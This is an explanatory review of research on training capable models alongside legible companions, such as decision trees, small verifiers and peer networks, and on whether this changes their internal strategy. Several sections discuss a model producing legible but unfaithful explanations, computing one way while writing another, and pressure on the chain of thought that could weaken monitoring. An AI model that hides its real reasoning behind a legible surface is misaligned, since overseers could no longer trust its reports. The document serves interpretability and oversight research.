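# Does training alongside a legible companion change a capable model's strategy?

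## What is a legible companion, and what would count as a change of strategy?

Training alongside a legible companion means training a capable model under an objective that also involves a weaker or more transparent model, the companion. Depending on the method, the capable model must agree with the companion, stay simple enough for the companion to imitate, convince it, or leave work that it can continue. Developers hope that the capable model will solve problems in ways that people can follow. Something is "legible" here if a given reader, human or model, can follow it and spot errors in it.

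We don't yet know whether such training changes the capable model's strategy or only how its answers and explanations look. A strategy is the computation a model uses to get from a problem to its answer, not what the model writes about that computation.

### Training on answers alone

A neural network learns by reducing a training loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones. After each batch of examples, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. For classification, the usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. This loss is about 0.05 when that probability is 95% and about 3 when it is 5%.

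Language models that solve mathematics problems are usually trained further by reinforcement learning with a checked answer. The model writes out intermediate steps, its chain of thought, and then a final answer. A program compares that answer with the known one, and the training algorithm makes successful solutions more likely. Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that nothing in this procedure depends on whether anyone could follow the steps.

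In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics with correctness as the only goal. Accuracy rose, but the solutions grew longer because the model worked each question in several ways. Late in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. Human contractors, given 45 seconds per solution, judged these solutions less accurately and more slowly than solutions from before the training.

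A current example is GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that writes notes in its own shorthand while playing unfamiliar puzzle games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reproduces notes such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", which record a sequence of moves. A patient reader can decode them with the game on screen. The odd wording may also help the model succeed. Jiao and colleagues cite token-level analyses that trace part of the gain from reinforcement learning to the positions where the trained model differs most from its earlier version.

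In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, defends the company's decision not to supervise the chain of thought. Training that scores only outcomes doesn't directly reward hiding anything in the written reasoning, so the reasoning can be useful for monitoring. A companion that scores or continues the reasoning puts training pressure on that text, so the methods in this family lose some of the protection Pachocki describes.

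### Four joint objectives

A joint objective makes the capable model's loss or reward depend on the companion as well as the task. It can do this in four ways.

The capable model may have to match the companion's predictions. The standard measure of mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the companion gives class *m* the probability q(m) and the capable model gives it p(m), the divergence on one example is the sum over all classes of q(m) · log(q(m)/p(m)). It is zero when the predictions are identical and positive otherwise. For example, if the companion gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the capable model gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. Swapping the two models gives about 0.31, because the divergence is not symmetric.

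In *Deep Mutual Learning*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2017) trained each of two networks on its own cross-entropy loss plus a matching penalty, the KL divergence from its peer's predictions. They updated the networks in turn, so the companion learned too. Their goal was accuracy, and the peer was an ordinary image classifier, often a smaller one, that was not legible. A matching penalty can also be used with a frozen companion, and Jiao and colleagues tried this for comparison with their main method.

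A different requirement is that a simple surrogate, such as a small decision tree, be able to imitate the capable model. In *Beyond Sparsity*, Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017) added a penalty to the task loss equal to a constant times the average number of yes-or-no questions a tree needs to reproduce the network's predictions. They refitted trees as the network changed, so the tree learns only by following the network, while the penalty pushes the network to be simple. Wu and colleagues began by observing that deep networks often have many solutions of similar accuracy, which leaves room to look for one that people can step through.

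In prover-verifier training, the capable model (the prover) is trained to write solutions that a weaker model (the verifier) rates as correct. Before each round, Kirchner and colleagues retrained the verifier from its starting weights on a changing mixture of right and wrong solutions, then kept it fixed while they trained the prover.

Tandem training requires a model to produce work that a partner can continue. In *Tandem Training for Language Models*, West, Anderson and colleagues (2025) had a senior model and a junior model take random turns writing each solution, and rewarded the senior when the joint solution was correct. The junior was frozen, so only the senior adapted.

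These companions are legible in different senses. A person can read a five-node tree from top to bottom. A small language model is as opaque inside as a large one, but it serves as a stand-in for a human reader of limited ability, which is partly why Kirchner and colleagues chose small verifiers. Each of the four objectives depends on the capable model's predictions or its text, and none includes a term for how the model arrived at them.

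### Answers, written reasoning and internal computation

Joint training may change a model's answers, its written reasoning, or its internal computation, and one can change without the others. West and colleagues consider a proof that the first *n* natural numbers sum to n(n+1)/2. They imagine a model that opens with a generating function, an advanced device that encodes a whole sequence in one expression, where a human collaborator would find induction easier to follow. If joint training leads the model to write the induction proof, its written reasoning has changed. But the model might still solve the problem internally with the generating function, then write out the induction argument because a partner can continue it. That would be surface agreement, meaning a match in outputs, wording or format without a change of strategy.

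Kirchner and colleagues also distinguish legibility from faithfulness. They describe a legible solution as one a reader can verify while "ignoring how the prover reasoned about it". A faithful account reports the computation that produced the answer. A solution can be easy to check without reporting that computation, which may be too tangled for anyone to check even when it is reported faithfully.

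A reasoning model's written steps are also part of its computation, because the model uses its earlier text to produce each new word. Changing the text can therefore change the strategy. How much it does depends on how much of the computation happens in the text, which is uncertain for the newest systems. Pachocki attributes much of a reasoning model's capability to its verbalised reasoning, but reports that OpenAI's models are becoming much smarter even without using it.

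The internal computation is the hardest to observe. Language models learn their own strategies during training, and these "arrive inscrutable to us" (Anthropic, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, 2025). Researchers can test a claim about a strategy by replacing the activity of one component and checking whether the answer changes. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, did this for ten training runs of a small language model, Pythia-160m, that differed only in random seed. The task was to complete a sentence with the right one of two names, and all ten runs were 91 to 99% accurate. In two runs, a single attention head, a component that moves information between words, was enough to carry the answer. Four runs needed two heads, three runs needed three, and in the last run the smallest sufficient set that the search found had five.

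By chance alone, training runs can produce models that score similarly but work differently inside. An internal difference between a model trained with a companion and one trained without is therefore weak evidence that the companion had an effect, unless the difference is larger than the usual variation between runs.

Not every internal difference amounts to a different strategy. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained pairs of small networks on handwritten digits. Each pair began from identical weights, learned two early tasks in opposite orders, and then received exactly the same data. In 16 of 20 pairs, the two networks' accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of each other and both above 97%. Their internal representations still differed, and so did about 3% of their predictions. Yet when Mutlu trained fresh linear classifiers on the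 frozen representations, with 500 labelled examples per digit, the two networks' representations worked almost equally well. In theoretical work on two-layer linear networks, *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) shows that one function can arise from different hidden representations, and that the same representations can support different functions. A score for how similar two networks' representations are is therefore weak evidence, on its own, about whether their strategies differ. Better evidence of a changed strategy is that the answer now depends on different information or different intermediate steps.

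### Two features that always coincide

An invented example shows the difficulty precisely. It resembles Colored-MNIST, a dataset of tinted handwritten digits that *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) uses to compare features. The task is to tell zeros from ones, and in the training data all the zeros are red and all the ones are green. The companion is a rule anyone can read, which labels a digit zero if its stroke closes into a loop. The capable model has learned to use the colour. Each gives 95% probability to the label that its own feature indicates.

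| Image | In the training data? | Companion's probability of "one" | Capable model's probability of "one" | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red zero | Yes | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Green one | Yes | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Green zero | No | 0.05 | 0.95 | 2.65 |
| Red one | No | 0.95 | 0.05 | 2.65 |

On the training images, the capable model has a cross-entropy of 0.05 and a divergence of zero. A model that used shape, as the companion does, would give the same output on every training image, so it would have the same cross-entropy and divergence. The same holds for any other loss computed only from the outputs on those images. The two models differ only on a green 0 or a red 1, where they disagree almost as strongly as they can.

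The other joint objectives have the same problem. A tree fitted to the capable model's predictions needs only one question, and "is there a loop?" reproduces those predictions as perfectly as "is the ink green?" does. The tree might therefore show the shape rule while the network relies on colour. If a verifier reads "the stroke closes, so this is a zero", the argument is correct and legible whichever feature produced the answer, and a partner could easily continue from it.

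Real networks do learn unintended features in this way. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a simple network to tell stars from moons in images where shape, size and position all indicated the class. People would use shape, but the network used position, and its performance fell to random guessing once the researchers moved the objects. No test on images like the training ones could have revealed which rule it had learned.

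Training can systematically favour one feature even when both give the same loss. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) reports that networks come to rely on one of two equally predictive features, and tend to prefer a feature with a linear relation to the label over one that needs a nonlinear transformation. A companion could change this preference early in training, while the two models' predictions still differ. Its confidence could also matter. If the companion gives a smudged zero only 60%, a capable model that uses colour and stays at 95% now incurs a matching penalty, although both models choose the same label. In the example, the losses are exactly equal because the two models agree in confidence as well as in their top answer.

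Testing a model on cases where features that usually occur together diverge has limits. The tester must first guess which features the model might be using, and some pairs of strategies never produce different behavior. In one example, two tiny networks, one with feedback loops and one without, had outputs that followed identical probabilities for every input at a chosen delay. No number of trials that set the input and read the output at that delay could tell them apart, but recording from a single internal unit distinguished them with odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

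### Two hypotheses and their predictions

One hypothesis is that joint training makes the capable model switch to a strategy that the companion, or a person, could follow. In the example, the jointly trained model would classify a green zero as a zero, while a control model trained on the same images without the companion would classify it as a one. Removing colour information inside the jointly trained model would not change its answers.

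The rival hypothesis is that the capable model keeps its strategy and learns to produce outputs that satisfy the companion. If so, it would call the green zero a one, as the control does, and would agree with the companion only on images like those in training. Its internals would differ from the control's no more than two control runs differ from each other, apart from whatever it had added to fit its wording to the companion.

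A capable model might also compute both its own answer and the companion's, then output whichever one the training rewarded. It could classify the green zero as a zero and still rely on colour wherever the companion had no influence. Its answers to the test images would fit the first hypothesis, and only an intervention on its internal computation would reveal the second strategy.

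## Does learning to agree with a weaker network change a stronger one inside?

Of the four joint objectives, matching predictions has the longest experimental record. Most of that record consists of accuracy scores, which measure outputs. There is less evidence about what happens inside the networks, and much of it comes from research on distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher, usually a larger, already trained network.

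### One update of mutual learning

Zhang and colleagues start two networks from different random weights and repeat these steps until training converges:

1. Draw a small batch of examples and compute both networks' predictions.
2. Adjust the first network's weights to lower its cross-entropy plus its matching penalty, the KL divergence from the second network's predictions.
3. Compute the predictions again.
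4. Adjust the second network in the same way, with the roles swapped.

Suppose the capable model gives three classes probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, the companion gives them 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and the first class is correct. The capable model's cross-entropy is −ln 0.90, or about 0.11 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Its matching penalty is 0.60 · ln(0.60/0.90) + 0.30 · ln(0.30/0.08) + 0.10 · ln(0.10/0.02), or about 0.31 nats.

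The direction of the update follows from the slopes of these two terms. A classifier computes a raw score for each class and converts the scores to probabilities. The slope of the cross-entropy with respect to each score is the predicted probability minus the target, which gives −0.10, +0.08 and +0.02. The slope of the matching penalty is the capable model's probability minus the companion's, which gives +0.30, −0.22 and −0.08. Added together, the slopes are +0.20, −0.14 and −0.06. Training moves against the slope, so it lowers the score of the correct class and raises the other two. If the scores moved by exactly these amounts, the capable model's probabilities would become 0.867, 0.108 and 0.025, and the penalty would fall to 0.22. The model would still choose the correct class, but with less confidence.

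With a frozen companion, such as the junior model in Jiao and colleagues' comparison runs, this pull would stop when the capable model's probabilities reached 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, halfway between the true label and the companion's probabilities. In mutual learning the companion is also learning, and both parts of its loss push it towards the correct class, so the pull weakens over time. In both cases the slopes depend only on the two models' probabilities, so the push does not depend on which feature the capable model uses, as with the coloured digits.

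### What the larger network gains

Zhang and colleagues tested pairs of networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Wide ResNet, the largest, has 36.5 million parameters, MobileNet has 3.3 million, and ResNet-32 has half a million. The table gives the percentage of test images each network classified correctly.

| Capable model | Companion | Capable model alone | Capable model in the pair | Companion alone | Companion in the pair |
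|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | ResNet-32 | 78.69 | 78.96 | 68.99 | 70.73 |
| Wide ResNet | MobileNet | 78.69 | 80.28 | 73.65 | 77.39 |
| MobileNet | ResNet-32 | 73.65 | 76.13 | 68.99 | 71.10 |
| Wide ResNet | Wide ResNet | 78.69 | 80.28 | 78.69 | 80.08 |

The larger network gained in every pair, so a companion that is much worse at the task need not make it worse. But the Wide ResNet gained as much from MobileNet as from a second copy of itself, which suggests that the gain did not come from the companion being smaller. Its gain from ResNet-32 was only 0.27 points, which could be noise, since the figures don't include the spread between repeated runs. In a test on recognising pedestrians across cameras, a larger network, InceptionV1, went from 65.26 to 65.34 in mean average precision when trained alongside MobileNet, which could also be noise.

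Zhang and colleagues attribute the gains to the probabilities of the wrong classes. Two networks soon predict the right label for each training image, but because they began from different weights, they assign different probabilities to the other classes. The matching penalty is large wherever one network gives almost no probability to a class that its peer gives some chance, so both spread their probability more widely. The average entropy of a ResNet-32's predictions on its training images was 1.71 nats after mutual learning and 0.26 after training alone. (Entropy is zero when all the probability is on one class and 4.6 nats when it is even across 100.) In another experiment, each of five networks matched the average of its four peers instead of each peer separately. The results were worse, apparently because the average, though more accurate, is also more sharply peaked on the true class.

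One test in "Deep Mutual Learning" went beyond outputs. The researchers added random noise to the weights of two trained MobileNets, and the training loss rose much less in the one that had trained with a peer. They conclude that mutual learning finds a wider minimum, a region of weights where small changes raise the loss only slightly. So the companion changed where training ended up, but a network's tolerance to noise doesn't show which features it uses.

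### Co-distillation of language models

The same objective later worked on small language models. In *Co-training and Co-distillation for Quality Improvement and Compression of Language Models*, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained a six-layer and a four-layer version of BERT, an early language model that learns by filling in hidden words. They trained both from scratch on about 30 million sentences, and each model's loss combined word prediction with a KL term towards the other model. They then fine-tuned the models on GLUE, a set of nine sentence-level tasks.

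The larger model scored 1.88 points higher on average than versions that received nothing from the smaller one. Those versions included a larger model trained alone and one trained beside a smaller model that copied it. Training the two side by side was not enough to produce the gain, so it seems to come from the larger model's matching term.

Lee and colleagues also varied the weights in the larger model's loss. With the task weight fixed at 1, weights of 1, 2 and 4 on the matching term brought gains of 0.36, 0.77 and 1.80 points over training alone. Raising both weights from 1 to 4 increased the gain from 0.36 to 1.02 points. This is odd because AdamW, the optimiser they used, rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients, so multiplying the whole loss by four should change little. Random variation between runs may account for much of these differences. The headline figure also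 comes from the best-performing weights, scored on the benchmark's development sets, so it probably overstates the benefit.

The smaller model benefited only after longer training. In judging whether sentences are grammatical, it scored 35.02 after ten passes through the training text, below the 40.94 of a conventionally distilled model. After twenty passes, it scored 46.23 and the conventionally distilled model scored 41.01. These scores measure task performance, not whether either model processed sentences differently.

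*Weak-Driven Learning* (2026) trains a strong and a weak language model together on a mixture of their raw scores, then keeps the strong one. The method relies on the weak model still giving noticeable probability to plausible wrong words that the strong model has nearly ruled out. In the three-class example, equal mixing gives combined probabilities of about 0.79, 0.17 and 0.05. The slopes for the strong model's scores are then −0.107, +0.083 and +0.024, so training raises the correct class and lowers the wrong ones, the reverse of the update in mutual learning. The extra push is small here but grows when the strong model is nearly certain, because ordinary training then supplies almost no slope. A strong model can evidently learn from a weak one's mistakes by moving away from them, so better accuracy doesn't show that it has adopted its partner's strategy.

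Developers may also not want the matching pressure to last. A textbook, *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), suggests reducing the weight on a small model's predictions as the large model becomes more capable. That makes sense for accuracy, but developers who want legibility would be removing the companion's influence late in training, when the capable model is most likely to find methods that the companion lacks.

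### Building the companion onto the capable model's features

In the methods so far, the companion affects the capable model only through its final predictions. Park, Cha and colleagues (2021) connected the two more directly in *Learning Student-Friendly Teacher Networks for Knowledge Distillation*. They divided a large image classifier and a small one into blocks of layers. At each division inside the large network, they attached a branch made of an adapter layer followed by the small network's remaining blocks. Each branch classifies the image using the features the large network has computed up to that point.

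The large network and its branches train together on three loss terms: the large network's cross-entropy, the branches' average cross-entropy, and the average KL divergence between each branch's predictions and the large network's. The branches take the large network's intermediate features as input, so their losses also push its earlier layers toward features that a small network can use. Park and colleagues then distilled a new small student from the trained large network.

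The weight on the KL term had a strong effect. These are accuracies on CIFAR-100, averaged over four pairings of networks.

| Weight on the KL term | Large network's accuracy (%) | Accuracy of the student distilled from it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No branches | 77.78 | 74.60 |
| 1 | 79.46 | 76.07 |
| 3 | 78.48 | 76.71 |
| 6 | 77.48 | 76.43 |
| 10 | 74.14 | 74.87 |

A low weight helped the large network, but a weight of 10 lowered its performance by 3.6 points. Even at 10, the weakened large network taught students slightly better than the standard teacher did. Some of the benefit at low weights may not come from agreement, since the branches also train the intermediate features directly on the true labels.

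The features transferred between companions of similar capacity. In one pairing, students averaged 76.66% when the branches shared their architecture and 76.56% when the branches had a different architecture of similar capacity. Two much smaller branch networks lowered the average to about 75%, below the 75.73% achieved with a standard teacher. In a second pairing, small branches still beat the standard teacher, but by less than matched ones did. A companion's capacity seems to matter more than its design. *SFT-KD-Recon* (2023) applied the scheme to reconstructing MRI scans, with branches that each output an image.

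Park and colleagues also measured internal similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA). This method calculates how similar a network's internal activity is for every pair of inputs, then measures how well those similarities match a second network's. Two networks score 1 if their activity is the same or if one's is a rotated or rescaled version of the other's. For one teacher-student pairing, averaged over seven distillation methods, CKA rose from 0.89 with standard teachers to 0.96 with jointly trained ones. The KL divergence between teacher and student predictions fell from 0.84 to 0.39.

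Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that a companion altered a capable model's internal features. The students and the distillation methods were the same in both conditions, so the difference must come from the teacher. But the measurement compares each teacher with its own student, which was trained throughout to imitate it. The measurement doesn't show how much the jointly trained teacher differed from a standard one, or whether it used different information to classify an image.

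### How well matching works

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) found in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* that training with a matching loss often fails to bring two networks into close agreement, even when nothing prevents it. They measured fidelity, the degree to which a student's predictions match its teacher's, separately from accuracy. In many of their experiments, the student had the same architecture as the teacher and trained only on the teacher's predictions, so the teacher's own weights would have been a perfect solution.

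On simple handwritten digits, a student network agreed with its teacher on more than 99% of test images. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-56 student agreed with its ResNet-56 teacher on fewer than 80% of test images, even with many synthetic images added to its training data. A smaller network, ResNet-20, agreed with its teacher on only 79% of its own training images. Extending training from 300 passes to 5,000 raised that to 83%.

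How closely the student matched its teacher depended on its initial weights. When Stanton and colleagues set these 37.5% of the way from random values to the teacher's final weights, the student reached nearly 100% agreement with the teacher. At 25% or less, it got stuck in a worse solution. In mutual learning, the two networks start from unrelated random weights and usually have different architectures, so there is little reason to expect the capable model to end up near its companion. The matching penalty can keep influencing the capable model throughout training without ever reaching zero.

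Raw agreement also needs a baseline. Stanton and colleagues point out that a model with 95% accuracy and one with 75% must agree on at least 70% of cases, even if they were trained separately. As a control, they distilled a second student from an independent teacher and checked how well it matched the first teacher. It often did nearly as well as the student trained to copy that teacher. Most of the agreement between two good classifiers can therefore come from both being right. Researchers who find high agreement between a capable model and its companion should run this control before attributing the agreement to joint training.

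Closer agreement also doesn't reliably go with better performance. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that networks never fully agreed with teachers of their own kind, but that closer agreement correlated strongly with the benefit of distillation on small datasets. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) measured how closely students' written reasoning resembled their teachers' and found only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation with the students' scores. The second study compared wording, so it measured surface agreement and not internal computation.

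### Circuits in distilled models

A more direct way to compare two networks' strategies is to find the circuit each one uses for a particular task, meaning the set of components that carries it out. Two studies did this for GPT-2, an early language model with twelve layers, and its distilled six-layer student, DistilGPT-2.

Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, gave a teacher model and its student number sequences to continue. The student had merged the work of two of the teacher's layers into one and dropped an attention head that detects repeated items. It also depended more heavily on the components it kept. Disabling the head that picks out numerals cut the teacher's margin in favour of the right answer by 33% and the student's by 88%. The teacher had other components that could do part of that head's work.

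Their work also shows how hard it is to reduce such comparisons to one number. They propose an alignment score that combines how similar matched components are with how much each contributes to the task. DistilBERT came closer to BERT's performance on the number task than DistilGPT-2 did to GPT-2's, yet its alignment score was lower, at 0.89 against 0.95. They take this as a sign that models can produce similar outputs through different computation. But on a task where the model must work out which of two people received an object, DistilGPT-2 had an alignment score of 0.92 even though, by their own figures, it ranked the wrong name above the right one. Because DistilGPT-2 fails this task, its high score can't be strong evidence that it shares GPT-2's strategy.

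Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *What Survives Distillation?*, studied that failure in GPT-2 and its distilled student, DistilGPT-2. The two models represented short stories similarly, with an average CKA (a similarity measure) of 0.92 across matched layers. On the two-name task, however, GPT-2 was right 94.8% of the time and DistilGPT-2 only 35.2%, worse than guessing. The teacher has attention heads that copy the correct name to the output, but none of the student's heads did this job. The student kept most of the teacher's performance on another task, completing a range of years with a later year. Head 1 in the student's layer 4 had a nearly identical attention pattern to the teacher's key head for that task, head 1 in layer 9 (correlation 0.945).

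Faumi and Sumanathilaka describe this as active remapping of the circuit into a shallower network, but copied weights are a simpler explanation. DistilGPT-2 began training with weights copied from every other layer of GPT-2, and copying would keep each head's number within its layer. The three pairs of heads that Haskins and Adams matched also have the same numbers in teacher and student. If the student inherited these heads, we can learn little from their survival about what matching outputs can do by itself. Their survival would fit the finding of Stanton and colleagues that students end up like their teachers when they start near them.

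In *Circuit Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025) deliberately tried to transfer a mechanism from a teacher model to its students. The teacher was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and one student had 3 billion parameters. The task was to track which object is in which box. They tested each student twice, once intact and once with every attention head outside the relevant circuit replaced by its average activity.

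| Training of the 3-billion-parameter student | Intact model | Circuit only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Teacher's outputs, all weights adjustable | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Teacher's outputs, only circuit heads adjustable | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Teacher's outputs plus CKA between matched heads | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Teacher's outputs plus CKA between randomly paired heads | 0.63 | 0.61 |

When all weights could change, learning from outputs improved the intact model by six points and the circuit by one, so most of the improvement must have come from outside the circuit. The circuit improved substantially only when Wadhwa and colleagues restricted which weights could change or rewarded internal similarity between the right heads.

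The teacher stayed fixed in all three circuit studies, so their findings are about students and apply only partly to capable models. DistilGPT-2 had to reorganise because it had half the layers. A capable model with a small companion has spare capacity, and could keep its own circuits while adjusting its confidence to suit the companion. Matching outputs would then constrain its strategy even less than it constrains a student's. This is an inference, because none of these experiments made the comparison that would settle it, between the circuits of a capable model trained with a companion and those of several trained without one.

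The companions here are also small but not legible, so people still couldn't check a capable model that came to work exactly as ResNet-32 does. The results of Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that transferring a strategy may require a training loss on the internal computation, which researchers can apply only if they already know which components of the source network carry out the strategy. Finding those components in a neural network takes considerable effort even for a single task, whereas they can be read directly from a decision tree or a list of rules.

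## Can a small tree or rule set simplify what a network computes?

Several groups have trained capable models to stay close to a companion that a person can read in full, such as a small decision tree, a short list of rules or a linear formula. They mostly report the capable model's accuracy and the companion's fidelity, meaning how closely its answers match the capable model's. Both measure outputs, but high fidelity is easy to mistake for evidence about the capable model's strategy.

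### Tree regularisation step by step

To compute their penalty on tree length, Wu and colleagues run the network on N training examples, round each output to yes or no, and fit a tree to those answers. For a network with weights W, the penalty is the average number of questions per example:

Ω(W) = (1/N) · Σ PathLength(tree, xₙ)

Training minimises the cross-entropy plus λ · Ω(W), where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If half the examples need two questions and half need four, Ω is 3.

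Gradient descent can't use Ω directly because Ω has no useful slope. A small change to one weight usually leaves the tree unchanged, and occasionally adds or removes a whole question. Wu and colleagues therefore train a second, smaller network to estimate Ω from all of the first network's weights. It learns from 50 to 100 examples, each pairing a set of weights with the path length of the tree fitted to them. Some examples come from recent stages of training and others from random weights or fresh training runs. The estimate varies smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can use it. In a speech experiment, they updated the estimator once every 25 passes through the data, and each pass took about 4% longer than with an ordinary penalty on the size of the weights.

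The penalty counts the tree's questions, and the loss has no term for disagreement between the tree and the network. The fitting procedure also limits the tree's detail, because every end point must contain at least five training examples and a pruning step then cuts the tree back. The network can therefore behave in complicated ways on a few cases without making its tree longer.

### Accuracy, path length and fidelity

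Wu and colleagues first tried the method on points in a square, where a parabola separated the two classes. Strong penalties on the size of the weights gave a nearly straight boundary and poor accuracy. The tree penalty gave a boundary made of horizontal and vertical steps, which a tree can reproduce with few questions. Because there were only two inputs, they could plot the network's answer everywhere in the square. The plots show that the network's input-output function (the answer it gives to each possible input) had changed.

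Their main experiments used recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. On artificial sequences, the tree penalty gave an AUC near 0.9 with an average path of 10 questions, while networks with standard penalties needed more than 25. On data from patients with sepsis, the tree penalty raised AUC by 0.05 to 0.1 at path lengths of 2 to 10. The gain on speech sounds was similar, but the paths were 20 to 30 questions long, which is a lot for a person to follow.

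The labels in the artificial task were based on a known rule, and even the smallest tree was consistent with it. In 7 of 10 training runs, the trees had exactly the same structure. This suggests that a strong penalty leads separate runs to similar functions, though it doesn't show that the networks were similar inside.

Fidelity, the share of test examples on which the tree and the network give the same answer, ranged from 81% to 93% across twelve prediction tasks. It was lowest for deaths in hospital among sepsis patients. A clinician who examined a tree for that outcome noticed that it gave some young patients with no organ failure a high risk of death, and others with organ failure a low one. Wu and colleagues took this as a clue about variables missing from the data. But the 81% figure, which comes from a smaller network trained on the same task, means the tree disagreed with the network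 in almost one case in five, so the odd pattern could be in the tree but not in the network.

Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues acknowledge in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (2019) that for some tasks there may be no network that is both accurate and close to one small tree. They propose dividing the inputs into regions that experts already treat differently, such as surgical and non-surgical patients in intensive care, and training the network to resemble a small tree in each region.

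### Rules and a network that train each other

A tree fitted in this way only follows the network. Nanfack, Temple and Frénay, in *Global Explanations with Decision Rules*, a 2021 conference paper, also train the network towards its rules. Each rule sets a lower and an upper limit on every feature, which marks out a box in the space of inputs. Because gradient descent can't handle abrupt edges, they turn each box into a bell-shaped probability distribution with smoothly cut sides, and allow two to four of them per class. Training then repeats three steps:

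1. Draw artificial examples from the rule model, ten for every training example.
2. Train the network for one pass on λ times its cross-entropy plus (1 − λ) times the KL divergence between the rules' predictions and its own on the artificial examples. The algorithm keeps resetting λ to improve both terms.
3. Relabel the training set with the network's answers and refit the rules.

The network has the same matching penalty as in mutual learning with a readable peer, but applied to artificial examples. In principle, these examples could separate features that always occur together in the training data, like colour and shape in the tinted digits. But the rule model learns its distributions from that data, so it would probably produce few of the missing combinations, such as green zeros.

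After training, Nanfack and colleagues fitted an ordinary decision tree to the network and measured how often the two agreed on test cases. Agreement was higher than for a network trained alone, rising from 77.3% to 81.5% on credit applications and from 88.4% to 92.0% on diabetes records, but only from 80.3% to 80.9% on a waveform task. Accuracy fell on five of the seven datasets, by at most 2.3 points. On the Magic gamma dataset, it fell from 82.8% to 80.6%, while a decision tree trained directly on the labels reached 82.7%, so a developer who wanted legibility could have used that tree instead.

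Acun and Nasraoui, at the University of Louisville, varied the strength of such a penalty in *In-Training Explainability Frameworks*. Their companion is a sparse logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, and the capable model is a factorisation machine, a model common in recommender systems. In the "pre-hoc" version, the companion guides the capable model's training. In the "co-hoc" version, both learn at once. The penalty is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average of the two models' KL divergences from the midpoint of their predictions.

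Fidelity here is an AUC between the two models, which measures how reliably the capable model ranks cases the companion labels positive above cases the companion labels negative. A score of 0.95 therefore doesn't mean that the models agree on 95% of cases. These are the pre-hoc results for predicting whether people liked a film, from a million ratings.

| Weight on the penalty | Fidelity to the companion (AUC) | Accuracy of the capable model (AUC) |
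|---|---|---|
| None | 0.888 | 0.808 |
| 0.5 | 0.940 | 0.803 |
| 0.75 | 0.970 | 0.795 |
| 1 | 0.986 | 0.790 |

The logistic regression alone scored 0.788. Acun and Nasraoui describe accuracy as relatively consistent across the weights, and it fell by less than 0.02. But the capable model's advantage over the logistic regression was only about that large, and 93% of it was gone at the highest weight. On applications for home-equity credit, however, the co-hoc model's accuracy was 0.774, compared with 0.770 without a penalty, and fidelity rose from 0.773 to 0.857.

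### A straight line near each example

Another approach requires the network to be simple only locally. In *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019) draw random points around each training example, compute the network's outputs there, and fit a linear formula to them. The penalty is the formula's mean squared error. Bends and jumps in the network's output increase the penalty, but a steep slope does not. Since every step of this calculation is differentiable, the method needs no second network to estimate the penalty.

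The fidelity score is the average squared gap between the network and a linear explanation at random points near a test example, so lower is better. For predicting a song's release year, the score fell from 0.117 to 0.029 when the explanations came from LIME, a common tool for fitting local linear models. The network's prediction error also fell, from 0.583 to 0.557. On house prices, the score fell from 0.140 to 0.057 with almost no change in error.

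For one house, LIME's explanation of the ordinary network gave non-zero weights to all 11 features, while its explanation of the penalised network gave them to only 7. This is weak evidence that the penalised network uses less information, because LIME fitted the ordinary network badly at that point, which makes the 11 weights a poor guide to what that network used. The fidelity score, where lower is better, was 1.15 for the ordinary network and 0.02 for the penalised one.

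The explanations helped people predict the network's behaviour. Plumb and colleagues asked participants to raise a predicted house price into a target range by changing one feature at a time. The 54 participants in the analysis needed 8.00 steps on average with the penalised network and 11.45 with the ordinary one.

### An interpreter attached to the hidden layers

In the methods above, the penalty depends on the network's outputs. *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation* (Parekh, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc, 2020) instead connects the companion to the network's internal features. Its interpreter converts the activity of one or two late layers of an image classifier into 24 to 36 "attributes", such as long sleeves or wheels, and predicts the class from a weighted sum of them.

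The two models train together. The loss includes the classifier's cross-entropy and a penalty for disagreement between the two models' predictions. Other terms encourage few active attributes per image, variety across images, and attributes from which another network can reconstruct the image. These terms also adjust the classifier's hidden layers, as with the branches that Park and colleagues attached. A small neural network computes the attributes, so a person can read only the final weighted sum.

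On CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs in ten classes, the classifier's accuracy was 84.5% when trained with an interpreter and 84.7% when trained without one. The interpreter predicted the same class as the classifier on 93.2% of test images, compared with 31.5% for LIME. Parekh and colleagues note that this comparison is unfair because LIME has no access to the hidden layers.

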